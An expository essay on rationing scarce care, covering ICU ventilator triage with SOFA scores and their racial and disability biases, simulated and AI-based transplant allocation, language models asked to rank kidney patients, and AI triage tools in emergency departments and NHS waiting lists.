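Intensive care units long admitted patients on a first-come, first-served basis. In 1997 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung and intensive care specialists, recommended this rule for choosing among patients who needed a bed and could benefit from one. John and Millum's efficiency argument for queues fits this setting well. Fleck and Murphy's *First Come, First Served in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018) accepts that the rule has much in its favour, but argues that admission does not entitle a patient to stay indefinitely.

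In March 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators, the Italian society of anaesthesia and intensive care, SIAARTI, advised against first-come, first-served allocation. It reasoned that once every bed is full, the rule amounts to a decision not to treat anyone who falls ill later. American states have emergency plans called crisis standards of care. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) report in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* that all of these plans abandon first-come, first-served when intensive care is overwhelmed and favour the patients most likely to survive.

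Nearly everyone who needs a ventilator will soon die without one, so urgency hardly distinguishes between these patients. The benefit of treatment then depends mainly on the chance of surviving with it. The sickest patients go last because that chance is lowest for them, not because their need is less urgent.

Most protocols estimated that chance with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from zero to four and adds the scores. Higher totals mean worse organ failure. A European working group designed SOFA in 1994 to describe illness in patients with sepsis, not to ration care. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies used the score.

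The table shows three influential versions. The death rates are calculated from Miller and colleagues' counts for 111,885 intensive care stays in 2014 and 2015, when patients received normal care.

| Priority | Pennsylvania: score (deaths) | New York: score (deaths) | Maryland: score (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–5 (3.6%) | 0–7 (4.9%) | 0–8 (5.6%) |
| 2 | 6–8 (12.2%) | 8–11 (21.3%) | 9–11 (24.2%) |
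| 3 | 9–11 (24.2%) | 12 or more (49.7%) | 12–14 (43.7%) |
| 4 | 12 or more (49.7%) | | 15 or more (67.4%) |

In a mild shortage, hospitals would turn away only patients in the lowest tier, and in a severe one they would treat only those in the highest. A patient with a score of 7 would then get a ventilator under the New York and Maryland versions but not under Pennsylvania's. Even in the lowest tier, between a third and a half of patients survived with normal care, so a hospital that excluded them would turn away many people it could have saved. The Pennsylvania and Maryland versions also lowered the priority of some patients with serious chronic illness.

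### Taking a ventilator away

A protocol that ranks only new patients still partly favors those who arrived first, because patients already on ventilators can keep them. Under New York's guidelines, doctors therefore reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone else.

If only the number of lives saved counts, withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one are equivalent. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and will die without it. With it, one has a 30% chance of surviving and the other has a 50% chance. Giving it to the second patient saves 0.2 more lives on average, whoever is using it now.

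Withdrawing treatment is harder to justify for other reasons. The hospital has already committed itself to the first patient, who relies on the treatment and may not agree to give it up. A doctor who removes the ventilator takes an active step that leads to their own patient's death, and may fear prosecution. If people think hospitals might do this to them, some may stay away until they are too ill to save.

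The time already spent on treatment also matters. Suppose the current patient has a 40% chance of survival and needs the ventilator for two more days, while a new patient has a 60% chance but needs it for ten. That is 20 percentage points of survival per day on the ventilator for the first patient and six for the second. A rule that moved the ventilator to whoever had the better chance of survival would waste much of the treatment already given.

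One argument for allowing doctors to withdraw treatment is that they can judge a patient's chances better after several days of treatment than on arrival. Another is that if they could never withdraw a ventilator, they might hesitate to try one on a patient whose chances were uncertain. A hospital can reduce the problem of broken commitments by explaining at the start that treatment is a trial for a set number of days.

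### SOFA in COVID-19 patients

SOFA often predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly. *COVID-19 Time of Intubation Mortality Evaluation (C-TIME)* cites a study in which SOFA, scored before patients went on a ventilator, had a c-statistic of 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports 0.88 among 320 patients at Henry Ford Hospital, only 111 of whom went on a ventilator. This group probably included a wider range of illness, and it is easier to tell mild cases from severe ones than to rank patients who all need life support.

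In a larger test, *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) followed 7,660 patients on life support at 22 midwestern hospitals, 90% of them with COVID-19. At the ten hospitals where they checked their models, SOFA alone had a c-statistic of 0.54. New York's three tiers scored 0.51, hardly better than drawing lots. At those hospitals, 77% of cases fell into New York's top tier, so in a severe shortage hospitals would have needed another rule to decide most cases.

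Adding age raised the figure to 0.62. In the earlier two-patient model, that would triple the gain over first-come order, though it would still be modest.

SOFA was also badly calibrated by age. It predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Hermsen and colleagues estimate that each decade of age adds as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points. New York's tiers would put an 80-year-old with a score of 5 ahead of a 30-year-old with a score of 9, although the older patient is far more likely to die according to the combined score. The outcome includes transfers to hospice, so some of the difference may be due to older patients choosing to stop treatment.

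### Calibration by race

In the 2014–2015 data, Black and white patients had the same median SOFA score, but Black patients died less often at a given score. In Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. To equalise the risk among patients who would qualify for care, Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points. By that standard, Pennsylvania's system would wrongly turn away 15.6% of Black patients in a severe shortage. In a mild shortage, it would wrongly turn away only 2.3%, but that would be more than half of the Black patients it excluded.

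One likely cause is creatinine, which SOFA uses to score kidney function. As in the kidney and liver systems, the same creatinine level does not mean the same thing in every group. Age probably contributes too, because the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and the comparison of tiers did not adjust for age. A smaller racial difference remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for age, diagnosis and chronic illness.

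Hermsen and colleagues' results also suggest that age explains only part of the gap. In their Chicago-area hospitals, SOFA predicted that 23.6% of Black patients' life-support episodes would end in death or hospice care. Adding age lowered the prediction to 22.7%, but the actual figure was 20.5%.

*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients in Yale's hospital system, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a score of 6 or more. This difference alone does not show that the score was biased, because the Black patients may have been sicker when they arrived.

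Even a perfectly calibrated score would not undo the inequalities that make some groups more likely to need intensive care. Tolchin, Hull and Kraschel (2020), in *Triage and justice in an unjust pandemic*, argue that triage should not worsen these inequalities but is a poor tool for correcting them. Miller and colleagues mention a more ambitious option, reserving some beds or ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients separately within each group.

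### Disability complaints and revised rules

Disability groups began filing complaints with the US health department's Office for Civil Rights in March 2020. An Alabama plan from 2010 had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. The state withdrew it in April. The same month, Pennsylvania removed criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities, and required doctors to assess each patient individually.

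Tennessee and Utah revised their plans later that year. Both told hospitals not to reassign ventilators that disabled patients had brought from home, and to adjust SOFA scores distorted by a disability. For example, a person who has never been able to speak gets the lowest mark for speech on the coma scale that SOFA uses. This can add two points to a SOFA score even if the person is otherwise healthy, enough to move a patient from 5 to 7 and out of Pennsylvania's top tier. Utah also stopped using long-term life expectancy to set priority.

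Guidance from the same office led many states to remove age from their plans. Hermsen and colleagues want it restored because it improves predictions of who will survive intensive care. Their argument does not depend on the whole-life view that Govind Persad, a co-author, had defended earlier. A protocol could use age to predict survival and still give a 70-year-old and a 30-year-old equal priority when their chances were the same. Opponents can reply that using age would still lower many older people's priority because of a group average.

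By 2025, states had changed whom their plans excluded more than how they predicted survival. Hermsen and colleagues still describe SOFA as the cornerstone of most American protocols. Researchers have since updated the score. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) found similar accuracy and calibration across recorded racial groups. But the new score underestimated deaths among the 14% of patients whose race was not recorded, who died at nearly twice the overall rate. The study tested the score on past intensive care records rather than during a shortage.

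In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. A 2022 law required doctors to choose between patients by their current, short-term chances of survival and barred them from taking intensive care away from one patient to give it to another. After doctors challenged the law, the court struck it down in 2025 because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

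## AI models that rank transplant candidates

Researchers use transplant records to build two kinds of system. The first is a predictive model, which estimates something about a patient, such as the chance of dying within 90 days. A separate rule sets how much that estimate counts. MELD and the British Transplant Benefit Score are simple examples. The second is a policy search, in which designers state a goal, such as gaining the most years of life from the available hearts, and software tests ranking rules on simulated patients until it finds one that serves the goal well. Nobody sets the weight for urgency directly, and urgent patients go first only as far as that serves the goal. The goal and the simulation therefore need the scrutiny that committees used to give to the weights.

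### A simulated heart list

*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, a December 2025 study led by computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, uses both approaches. Its simulator replays the records of American donors and candidates from 2019, and three models trained on registry data estimate what those records don't include. One model, trained on 756,299 past offers, predicts whether a hospital would accept a given heart for a given patient. It scores an offer that led to a transplant above one that did not about 90% of the time. The other two models, which predict survival after a transplant (c-statistic 0.60) and survival without one (0.73), are much weaker.

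The simplest new policy gives each heart to the compatible patient with the largest predicted gain in median survival. It resembles the British liver score but has no five-year limit. The researchers also tested two changes to the current tiers. One rules out any transplant predicted to shorten the patient's life. The other ranks patients within a tier by predicted gain instead of waiting time. The figures in the table are sums of the study's monthly averages.

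| Rule | Predicted years of life gained, January to March 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Current tiers | 3,052 | |
| Tiers, ranked by gain within each tier | 3,358 | +10% |
| Tiers, without transplants expected to shorten life | 3,820 | +25% |
| Tiers with both changes | 4,347 | +42% |
| Largest predicted gain first | 4,599 | +51% |

Together, the two changes achieve more than four-fifths of the improvement while keeping the urgency tiers. On these figures, the current system loses more years through transplants that do not help the recipient than through using waiting time to break ties.

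### Leaving hearts for patients with fewer chances

Ranking by immediate gain ignores who could use the next heart. As with lungs, type O patients can use only type O hearts, while type AB patients can use any. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a type O heart would bring an AB patient 10 units of benefit and a type O patient slightly less. If the AB patient gets it, the type O patient can't use the type A heart that arrives next, and the total benefit is 10. If the type O patient gets it, the AB patient can take the second heart, and the total is 19.

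A potential is a number that the software subtracts from a patient's predicted benefit to reflect how well that patient can wait for another heart. If the AB patient has a benefit of 10 and a potential of 3, and the type O patient has a benefit of 9 and a potential of 1, their scores are 7 and 8, so the type O patient goes first.

To learn the potentials, the researchers first calculated the best assignment for a past period, knowing every donor who arrived. They then trained a small neural network until the patient matched to each donor in that assignment tended to score highest on the list. The network's 34 inputs include the mix of blood types among waiting patients. The researchers trained it on reshuffled versions of the first three months of 2019 and tested it on the rest of the year.

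| Policy | Average predicted years gained per month |
|---|---|
| Current tiers | 1,422 |
| Composite score | 2,354 |
| Largest predicted gain first | 3,280 |
| Predicted gain with learned potentials | 3,302 |
| Perfect foresight | 3,475 |

OPTN had not proposed weights for a heart composite score, so the researchers chose weights that did well in their own training. Compared with ranking by gain alone, looking ahead adds only 22 years a month, less than 1%. In the December study, simpler potentials based on blood type alone added 1.6%. That study also tried holding donors declared dead by brain criteria for up to two days so that the software could match up to five hearts at once. This added 1% to 3%. Nearly all the advantage of these policies therefore comes from ranking by predicted benefit and depends on how accurate the predictions are.

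Overall waiting-list mortality was similar under all the policies. Under each policy, patients with blood type O had the lowest transplant rates and the highest risk of death, as expected from the lung committee's experience with type O.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulation uses the same predictions to select patients and to measure how much they benefit, which can inflate the reported gain. Imagine 100 candidates who would each gain exactly eight years from a heart, and a model whose predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of two years. The highest of the 100 predictions will average about 13 years. A policy that picks that candidate gains eight years, but the simulator records 13. The current tiers do not select patients by prediction, so their results are not inflated in this way, and the simulation reports a five-year advantage that does not exist.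 Real candidates do differ, so some of the reported gain is probably genuine, but with a c-statistic of 0.60 for survival after transplant, the inflation could be large.

The totals also depend on how researchers build the simulator. Both studies simulated the policy of largest predicted gain for April to December 2019, with the same distance limit and with hospitals accepting every offer. The policy's average monthly total was 1,954 years in the December study and 3,280 in the later one. One possible reason for the difference is that the December study used median survival and the later one used average survival, which a few very long survivors can raise.

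When a simulated new policy passes over a patient who actually received a heart, no record shows what would have happened to that patient without the transplant. The December simulator assumes that such patients stay stable. Many of them received hearts because they were in danger, so the assumption understates the risk of making urgent patients wait.

Simulated hospitals also behave as real ones did under the current rules and ratings, because the acceptance model copies those past decisions. Anagnostides and colleagues, from the same research group, found that heart transplants and acceptance rates rise in May, just after the reporting window for hospital ratings closes in April. The effect is small, but it could mean that some hospitals postpone risky operations. A different ranking or rating system would change such choices. Hospitals would also have new reasons to influence the inputs,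 which include creatinine and blood pressure.

When simulated hospitals had to accept every offer, the years gained rose by about 23%. But surgeons sometimes decline a heart for a reason the registry doesn't record, and the simulator would then count a bad transplant as a good one.

### Patients whose untreated survival nobody saw

As in Owen's case, no one can know how long a patient who gets a heart would have lived without it. The usual solution, which the December study adopts, is to follow each patient only until the transplant. This works if transplanted patients would otherwise have done about as well as similar patients who kept waiting, which is unlikely when the sickest patients get hearts first.

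A model fitted only to patients who did not receive a transplant can underestimate the risk of dying without one. For example, 100 patients might have records that look alike, though 50 are frail in a way that doctors can see but the registry does not record, and 50 are stable. Without a transplant, 60% of the frail patients and 10% of the stable ones would die within 90 days, so the true risk for the whole group is 35%. If doctors quickly find hearts for 40 of the frail patients, 10 frail and 50 stable patients are left. Of these 60, 11 die, or 18%, so a model fitted to them would put the risk at about half its true level.

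This may explain some of the cases in which the December study predicts that a transplant would shorten life. If the model underestimates the danger to very sick patients, it overestimates how long they would live without a new heart, and a life-saving transplant can look harmful. The low priority that the British liver score gave some cancer patients may have had a similar cause. *From prediction to practice* reports that adding liver cancer to a patient's record raised the predicted survival without a transplant.

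One correction gives more weight to patients who resemble those who left. If the registry had recorded frailty, researchers could see that only one in five frail patients stayed on the list and count each remaining frail patient five times. The 10 who stayed would then represent 50 patients and 30 deaths. Adding the 5 deaths among stable patients gives the correct 35%. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), built to test Eurotransplant's kidney allocation rules, uses this method to estimate how long patients would survive on the list if there were no transplants. It predicts each patient's chance of a transplant from facts such as age, blood group, type of kidney disease, antibodies and country.

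The correction depends on three conditions. The recorded facts must account for any link between getting a transplant and being likely to die, so the correction would not have helped with the unrecorded frailty. The model of who gets a transplant must be right. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of staying untreated. If only 2% of one kind do, each of them represents 50 people, and one unusual death can distort the estimate. The most urgent heart patients typically get a heart within days, so they come close to violating this last condition.

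The records have a similar gap for recipients who are still alive, because nobody knows yet how long they will live. Researchers can reweight the records or fill in the missing years with another model's predictions, but those predictions bring in that model's errors. Neither method can supply data on people whom hospitals never listed. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* warns that a model trained on such records can turn past inequality in access into an apparently objective rule.

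### Picking the right patient

A c-statistic averages over all pairs of patients, but an organ goes to only one patient. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) describes a model that ranks 100 candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Its c-statistic is 0.98, even though the heart goes to the patient who would do worst with it.

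One paper retrains survival models to concentrate on the top of the ranking. In a test on recipients whose survival was already known, the patient whom standard models ranked first lived on average 22% to 29% as long as the longest survivor. Retraining raised this to between 40% and 49%. The paper estimates that the improvement could add nearly 50,000 years of life annually in the United States, which is hard to believe. It assumes 4,000 transplants a year that last a median of 12 years, or 48,000 years in total. Adding nearly 50,000 more would mean doubling the average to about 24 years, but the models count no more than 20. Also, the best candidate needs only one heart, so the next must go to someone else.

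*Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports a more modest benefit for kidneys. A donor's two kidneys often go to different people, so researchers can check whether a model would have picked the recipient who survived longer. Choosing between the two recipients with a model would have gained 1.5 to 2.5 years per transplant compared with choosing at random. However, current policy does not choose at random, and the comparison leaves out how long each person would have lived on dialysis.

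### Learning when to leave the list

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict whether one of the first 100 offers will place a kidney, and to suggest out-of-sequence allocation when the predicted chance is below a cut-off. The cut-off is 1 / (1 + β), where β is the harm of skipping patients unnecessarily divided by the harm of leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order. The paper sets β at 0.5, which puts the cut-off at two-thirds, so the system would suggest skipping patients even for a kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance. A committee that considered the two harms equal would set the cut-off at 50%.

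The system defers to a person or a more complex model when it is too uncertain about which side of the cut-off a kidney falls on. In a test on past data, it deferred 6.5% of cases and settled the rest with rules that people can read. It flagged 70% of the unused kidneys with a KDPI below 85%, though surgeons might still have declined them.

Past decisions may have been wrong, so Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules learned from them with medical research and mark doubtful ones for review, especially those that treat high creatinine in a donor as a reason to skip the list. The training data exclude donors whose match runs show out-of-sequence placement, so the models learned nothing from the kidneys that organizations had decided to place that way.

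### Asking people about goals

The researchers chose to have the heart policies maximise years of life, and they acknowledge that other goals are possible. One way to involve the public is to ask how much each attribute of a patient should count, as OPTN did for lungs. Anagnostides and colleagues object that this method confuses means with ends. For example, a survey on heart allocation gave a weight of 13.9% to having been a living donor. That weight does not improve survival among the patients already waiting, but it might encourage more people to donate. Respondents can judge whether they want more donors, but they cannot easily work out how many donors a weight of 13.9% would produce.

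In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead ask people to compare hypothetical results for the whole system, such as one with fewer deaths on the waiting list and another with longer survival after transplant. Each answer rules out some of the weights a person might place on these goals, and about 40 questions are enough for one person. Software then searches for an allocation policy that does well by the participants' combined weights. By this measure, current heart allocation rules achieve 66% of what a policy with perfect foresight could, and the new policy achieves 95%.

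The method assumes that a person's values form a weighted sum of the goals. The researchers prove that without some such restriction, the information needed to find the best result can grow exponentially with the number of goals. They also found that language models given participants' explanations of their choices predicted the answers no better than the weighted sum. But a weighted sum cannot express an absolute limit, such as a rule that no blood group may have twice the death rate of another.

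Comparing totals also leaves out what the system owes to particular people, such as the commitment that John and Millum think it makes to those in a queue. Someone who cares about that commitment can't express this by choosing between two sets of totals. Respondents can also still answer out of self-interest, since staff at a small rural hospital gain from wider sharing of organs and staff at a large urban one may lose.

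In *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, Lin (2025) restores urgency as a limit on maximising expected benefit after transplant. The rule uses a predicted difference in benefit only if the prediction is reliable enough, and it does not pass over a patient at high risk of imminent death for a marginal or uncertain gain. Farah stands to gain 1.1 years more than Owen from the same heart. Whether Owen keeps his priority under this rule depends on whether 1.1 years counts as marginal, which someone still has to decide.

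### Language models as judges

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can rank patients without any training on transplant records. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on dilemmas that earlier studies had put to people. When one patient was better placed in every respect, the models mostly made the same choice as most people. When considerations conflicted, the models often chose on the basis of a single attribute. DeepSeek's models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. In the most disputed cases, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and less to waiting time.

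The models also rarely chose to flip a coin, though people often did. Further training on human choices raised one model's accuracy in predicting individual decisions from 58% to 77%, but most of the retrained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a candidate.

A later test seems to contradict this. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two kidney patients who were identical except that one had a habit, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Models set to reason before answering chose that patient 9.4% of the time, and models that answered without reasoning first did so 24.7% of the time. Most models chose at random, even though they agreed that the patient was responsible for the habit. Hosseini and colleagues explain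 the contrast by the design of the cases. In this test the patients were medically equal, and most of the models considered it unfair to use the one remaining difference.

Agreement with the majority is a poor test of whether a model allocates well. Many ethicists reject blame as a criterion, and Persad and colleagues recommend choosing at random between medically equal patients.

Ordinary matching software applies its criteria the same way every time, but AI models may not. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked three models, all now outdated, to choose among real candidates from OPTN data. All 15 candidates for each kidney were compatible with it, so removing blood type, height and weight from the records should have mattered little. Without those details, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose women disproportionately often, while Gemini 2.0 Pro chose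 men disproportionately often. In a separate test of whether kidneys suited particular patients, Claude found 94% of the suitable pairs without instructions but only 50% when given the criteria.

### What is in use

According to *Beyond generic principles* (Primc, 2026), classical statistical models were in clinical use in transplantation as of September 2026, while machine learning in the stricter sense remained largely in research, development or pilot projects. For livers, *Transforming liver transplant allocation with artificial intelligence and machine learning* likewise found no machine-learning method in clinical use for allocation. Numbers learned from data do affect rankings, but only in fixed formulas such as MELD 3.0, the British liver score and the survival estimates in the American lung score. The heart policies and the kidney system described here have run only on past data.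 Murray and colleagues report that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced work on language models for organ allocation.

Primc argues that allocation needs more explainable models than other transplant decisions do. A patient can agree to let an opaque but accurate model help decide whether to accept an organ, but ranking affects everyone on the list, including patients who lose priority without having agreed to the model's use. Explaining one patient's predicted survival is also not enough, because it does not show why another patient ranked higher.

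Anagnostides and colleagues point out that hospitals already trust software they cannot follow in detail. In kidney exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible living donors swap donors, and complex optimization programs arrange the swaps. Clinicians accepted these programs after extensive testing. But a patient passed over for a heart may die before another becomes available, while a kidney patient left out of one round of swaps still has a willing donor to offer in the next.

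## AI triage in emergency departments and on treatment waiting lists

Machine-learning systems for ranking transplant candidates have mostly run on past data, but hospitals already use AI to help decide which emergency patients to see first. Some systems suggest a triage level to a nurse, while others are language models that read notes or question patients. Health services also use software to estimate which patients waiting for surgery would suffer most from a delay.

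### A suggested level for the nurse

Some of the most detailed evidence from routine use concerns TriageGO, a tool that three American emergency departments in one health system adopted between May 2021 and April 2023. The first results appeared in *NEJM AI*. A follow-up by Levin (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explains that the tool uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems. Models fitted separately for each hospital predict the patient's chances of critical illness (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital.

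If the chance of critical illness or emergency surgery passes a threshold, the tool suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise it suggests level 3, 4 or 5, based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the suggestion and the reasons for it within seconds, and can choose a different level.

The table compares the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with 180 days afterwards.

| | Before | After |
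|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The number of patients in the two most urgent levels hardly changed, from 22,769 before to 22,721 after. The tool mainly moved people from the crowded middle level to the lower ones, where many could use a fast-track area. After adjusting for other differences, Levin attributes about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

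Every department in the comparison adopted the tool, so other changes may explain part of the result. At the first site, the "before" period included a pandemic winter, when many people avoided hospitals, so some of the growth in visits may be a return to normal levels. The figures also measure patient flow rather than safety. A department can shorten its median stay while a few very ill people wait longer, so a shorter median stay does not show that staff missed fewer emergencies.

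Hospitals have a financial reason to adopt such tools even without that evidence. Levin estimates that if a full department became 5% more efficient, it could pay up to $66 per visit for the software and still break even, because most of its costs stay fixed when it treats more people. If costs rose in proportion to visits, the limit would be less than $5. Some of the paper's authors work for the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer.

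### A randomised trial with an implausible result

Randomisation should give stronger evidence. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital to AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester scale. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI support than with the Manchester scale, and the complication rate was 4.4% compared with 10.3%.

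The mortality result is hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, the reported margin of error implies roughly 380 deaths in the Manchester group, or about 6% of the adults. In most emergency departments, far fewer than 1% of patients die before leaving. Better triage also cannot save patients who would have died even if a doctor had seen them sooner. Unless other hospitals reproduce the result, it is a poor basis for estimating how many lives AI triage saves.

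Most other studies test predictions without changing anyone's care. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. In the four they could pool, models predicting critical illness or deterioration had a c-statistic of 0.87. Few studies reported calibration properly or tested a model at new hospitals.

Ashour and El-Banna also estimated that, under their assumptions, AI support with such accuracy would prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but would move up 45 to 120 additional patients unnecessarily. That may be a good trade-off on a quiet day, but in a full department each unnecessary upgrade puts another patient ahead of people whose need may be greater.

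A model can also predict well without improving the order of treatment. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, compared a model with more than 500 nurses at predicting hospital admission over nearly 50,000 visits. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that adding the nurses' predictions did not make the model significantly more accurate. Staff use such predictions mainly to prepare beds. A patient with a broken hip will almost certainly need admission, but can often wait longer for a doctor than one with a severe allergic reaction, who may go home the same day.

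### Written cases and real conversations

Language models can use details that a fixed form leaves out. In a test that Healthcare Dive reported in 2024, a general-purpose language model read pairs of emergency patients' histories and picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time. In the two-patient model described earlier, that accuracy would capture more than three-quarters of the possible gain over treating patients in order of arrival.

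But those histories came from notes that staff had already written. A triage nurse has to decide what to ask, and a patient may mention the most important symptom last. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models nurse–patient conversations a few turns at a time. Clinicians wrote 50 of the conversations and a language model generated 425.

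Three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93 for agreement with the correct triage level, while the best model scored 0.30 on the same conversations. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large errors count more than small ones. The models tended to settle on the patient's first complaint and give too little weight to what came later. They did much better on completed records, so tests on those records can greatly overstate how well a model would do at the front desk.

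A questionnaire study in Vilnius also found doctors and nurses better than ChatGPT at triage, according to EUSEM's *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients*. Neither study tested nurses working with a model, which is how the researcher who presented the Vilnius findings recommends using one.

### Triage before the patient reaches a doctor

Patients can also use AI triage at home. They answer questions about their symptoms, and the tool directs them to a pharmacy, a general practitioner or an emergency department, or offers them an appointment. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the lowest under-triage rate may have counted only errors likely to cause harm.

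No study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, but some of the studies were too small for this to be very reassuring. In one study of 126 assessments, none of the under-triaged patients had life-threatening symptoms. Even if the tool dangerously underrated 2% of patients, a study of that size would include no such case about one time in thirteen.

One GP practice near London let an AI system offer appointments without staff sorting the requests first. The wait for a bookable appointment fell from 11 days to three, according to an NHS-funded evaluation described in *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024). Same-day appointments fell by 69%, and the practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. Better use of appointments may explain much of the improvement, because a small increase in capacity can shorten the queue considerably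 when a service is nearly full. The average wait does not show whether the most urgent patients were seen sooner.

*AI triage in general practice*, an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, describes a study of whether AI shortens delays for online requests that practice staff class as urgent or emergency.

The software from the London practice is now available to more than a million patients through the NHS App, according to NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. In July 2026 the NHS also announced AI in the app to direct patients to the right service, with 200,000 people due to use it in the first year. Stan (2026) reports that health leaders questioned the evidence for it, in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*. Also that month, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) published their plan for evaluating such tools in the NHS, *The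 Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*.

### Reordering the list for surgery

Most people waiting for planned operations are eventually treated, but some deteriorate first. A study publicised by GIRFT, an NHS improvement programme, found that many patients in England who are waiting for a procedure are admitted to hospital for emergencies that earlier treatment might have prevented. If software could identify these patients, hospitals could operate on them sooner.

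Slides from NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, a regional health body, describe one such tool, which estimates how much a delay would change each patient's risk of death and complications from surgery. This is close to what the two-patient rule requires, because it measures the harm of waiting. Suppose Keith's risk of dying from his operation is 5% now and would be 5.1% in three months, while Joan's would rise from 1% to 2%. A ranking by current risk would put Keith first, but a delay would increase Joan's risk more. As with transplant candidates, the effect of delay is hard to predict. Surgeons bring forward patients who seem to be getting worse, so the records of those who keep waiting make delay look safer than it is.

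The tool ranks patients within the priority codes that doctors assign and within bands of waiting time, so someone who joined the list last week does not automatically overtake everyone who has waited a year. In pilots, 15% of the doctors' codes differed from the AI's assessment. A second look might help in those cases, but the figure does not establish whether the doctors or the AI were right.

NHS Cheshire and Merseyside credits the programme with an 8% fall in emergency admissions among waiting patients and a 66% fall in the need for intensive care among those at highest risk. It also reports that the number of people waiting more than a year fell by nearly 30% within six weeks. Reordering a list does not create operating time, so the AI's ranking alone probably did not cause such a rapid fall. The pilots found duplicate entries, and removing them would shorten the list without treating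 anyone.

An independent evaluation of a tool used in one regional health system, *From Standalone AI to National Workflow* (Richardson, Oviosu and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It found that hospitals were not using the tool as intended. Staff mostly used it to choose patients for prehabilitation, such as exercise and advice before surgery. The evaluation compared the results of prehabilitation with those of matched patients, but only modelled the benefit of treating high-risk patients sooner. The modelling suggested that reordering the waiting list could prevent emergencies if hospitals built the tool into their normal scheduling.

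AI can also reorder scans waiting for a radiologist, for example by moving a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top. This helps only if the scan would otherwise have waited and someone acts on the result quickly.

### Choosing what to predict

A model can be accurate and still rank patients unfairly if it predicts the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted future medical costs as a substitute for need. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from 17.7%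 to 46.5%.

Triage models usually predict clinical events, such as hospital admission, that also depend on other people's decisions. Admission can depend on free beds, insurance, or whether anyone is at home to help. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients in each of two groups need admission, but doctors admit all 30 in the first group and only 24 in the second. A model trained on these records would estimate the risk of admission at 30% for the first group and 24% for the second. If triage level 3 begins at 25%, the model would put typical patients from the first group in level 3 and equally ill patients from the second in the less urgent level 4.

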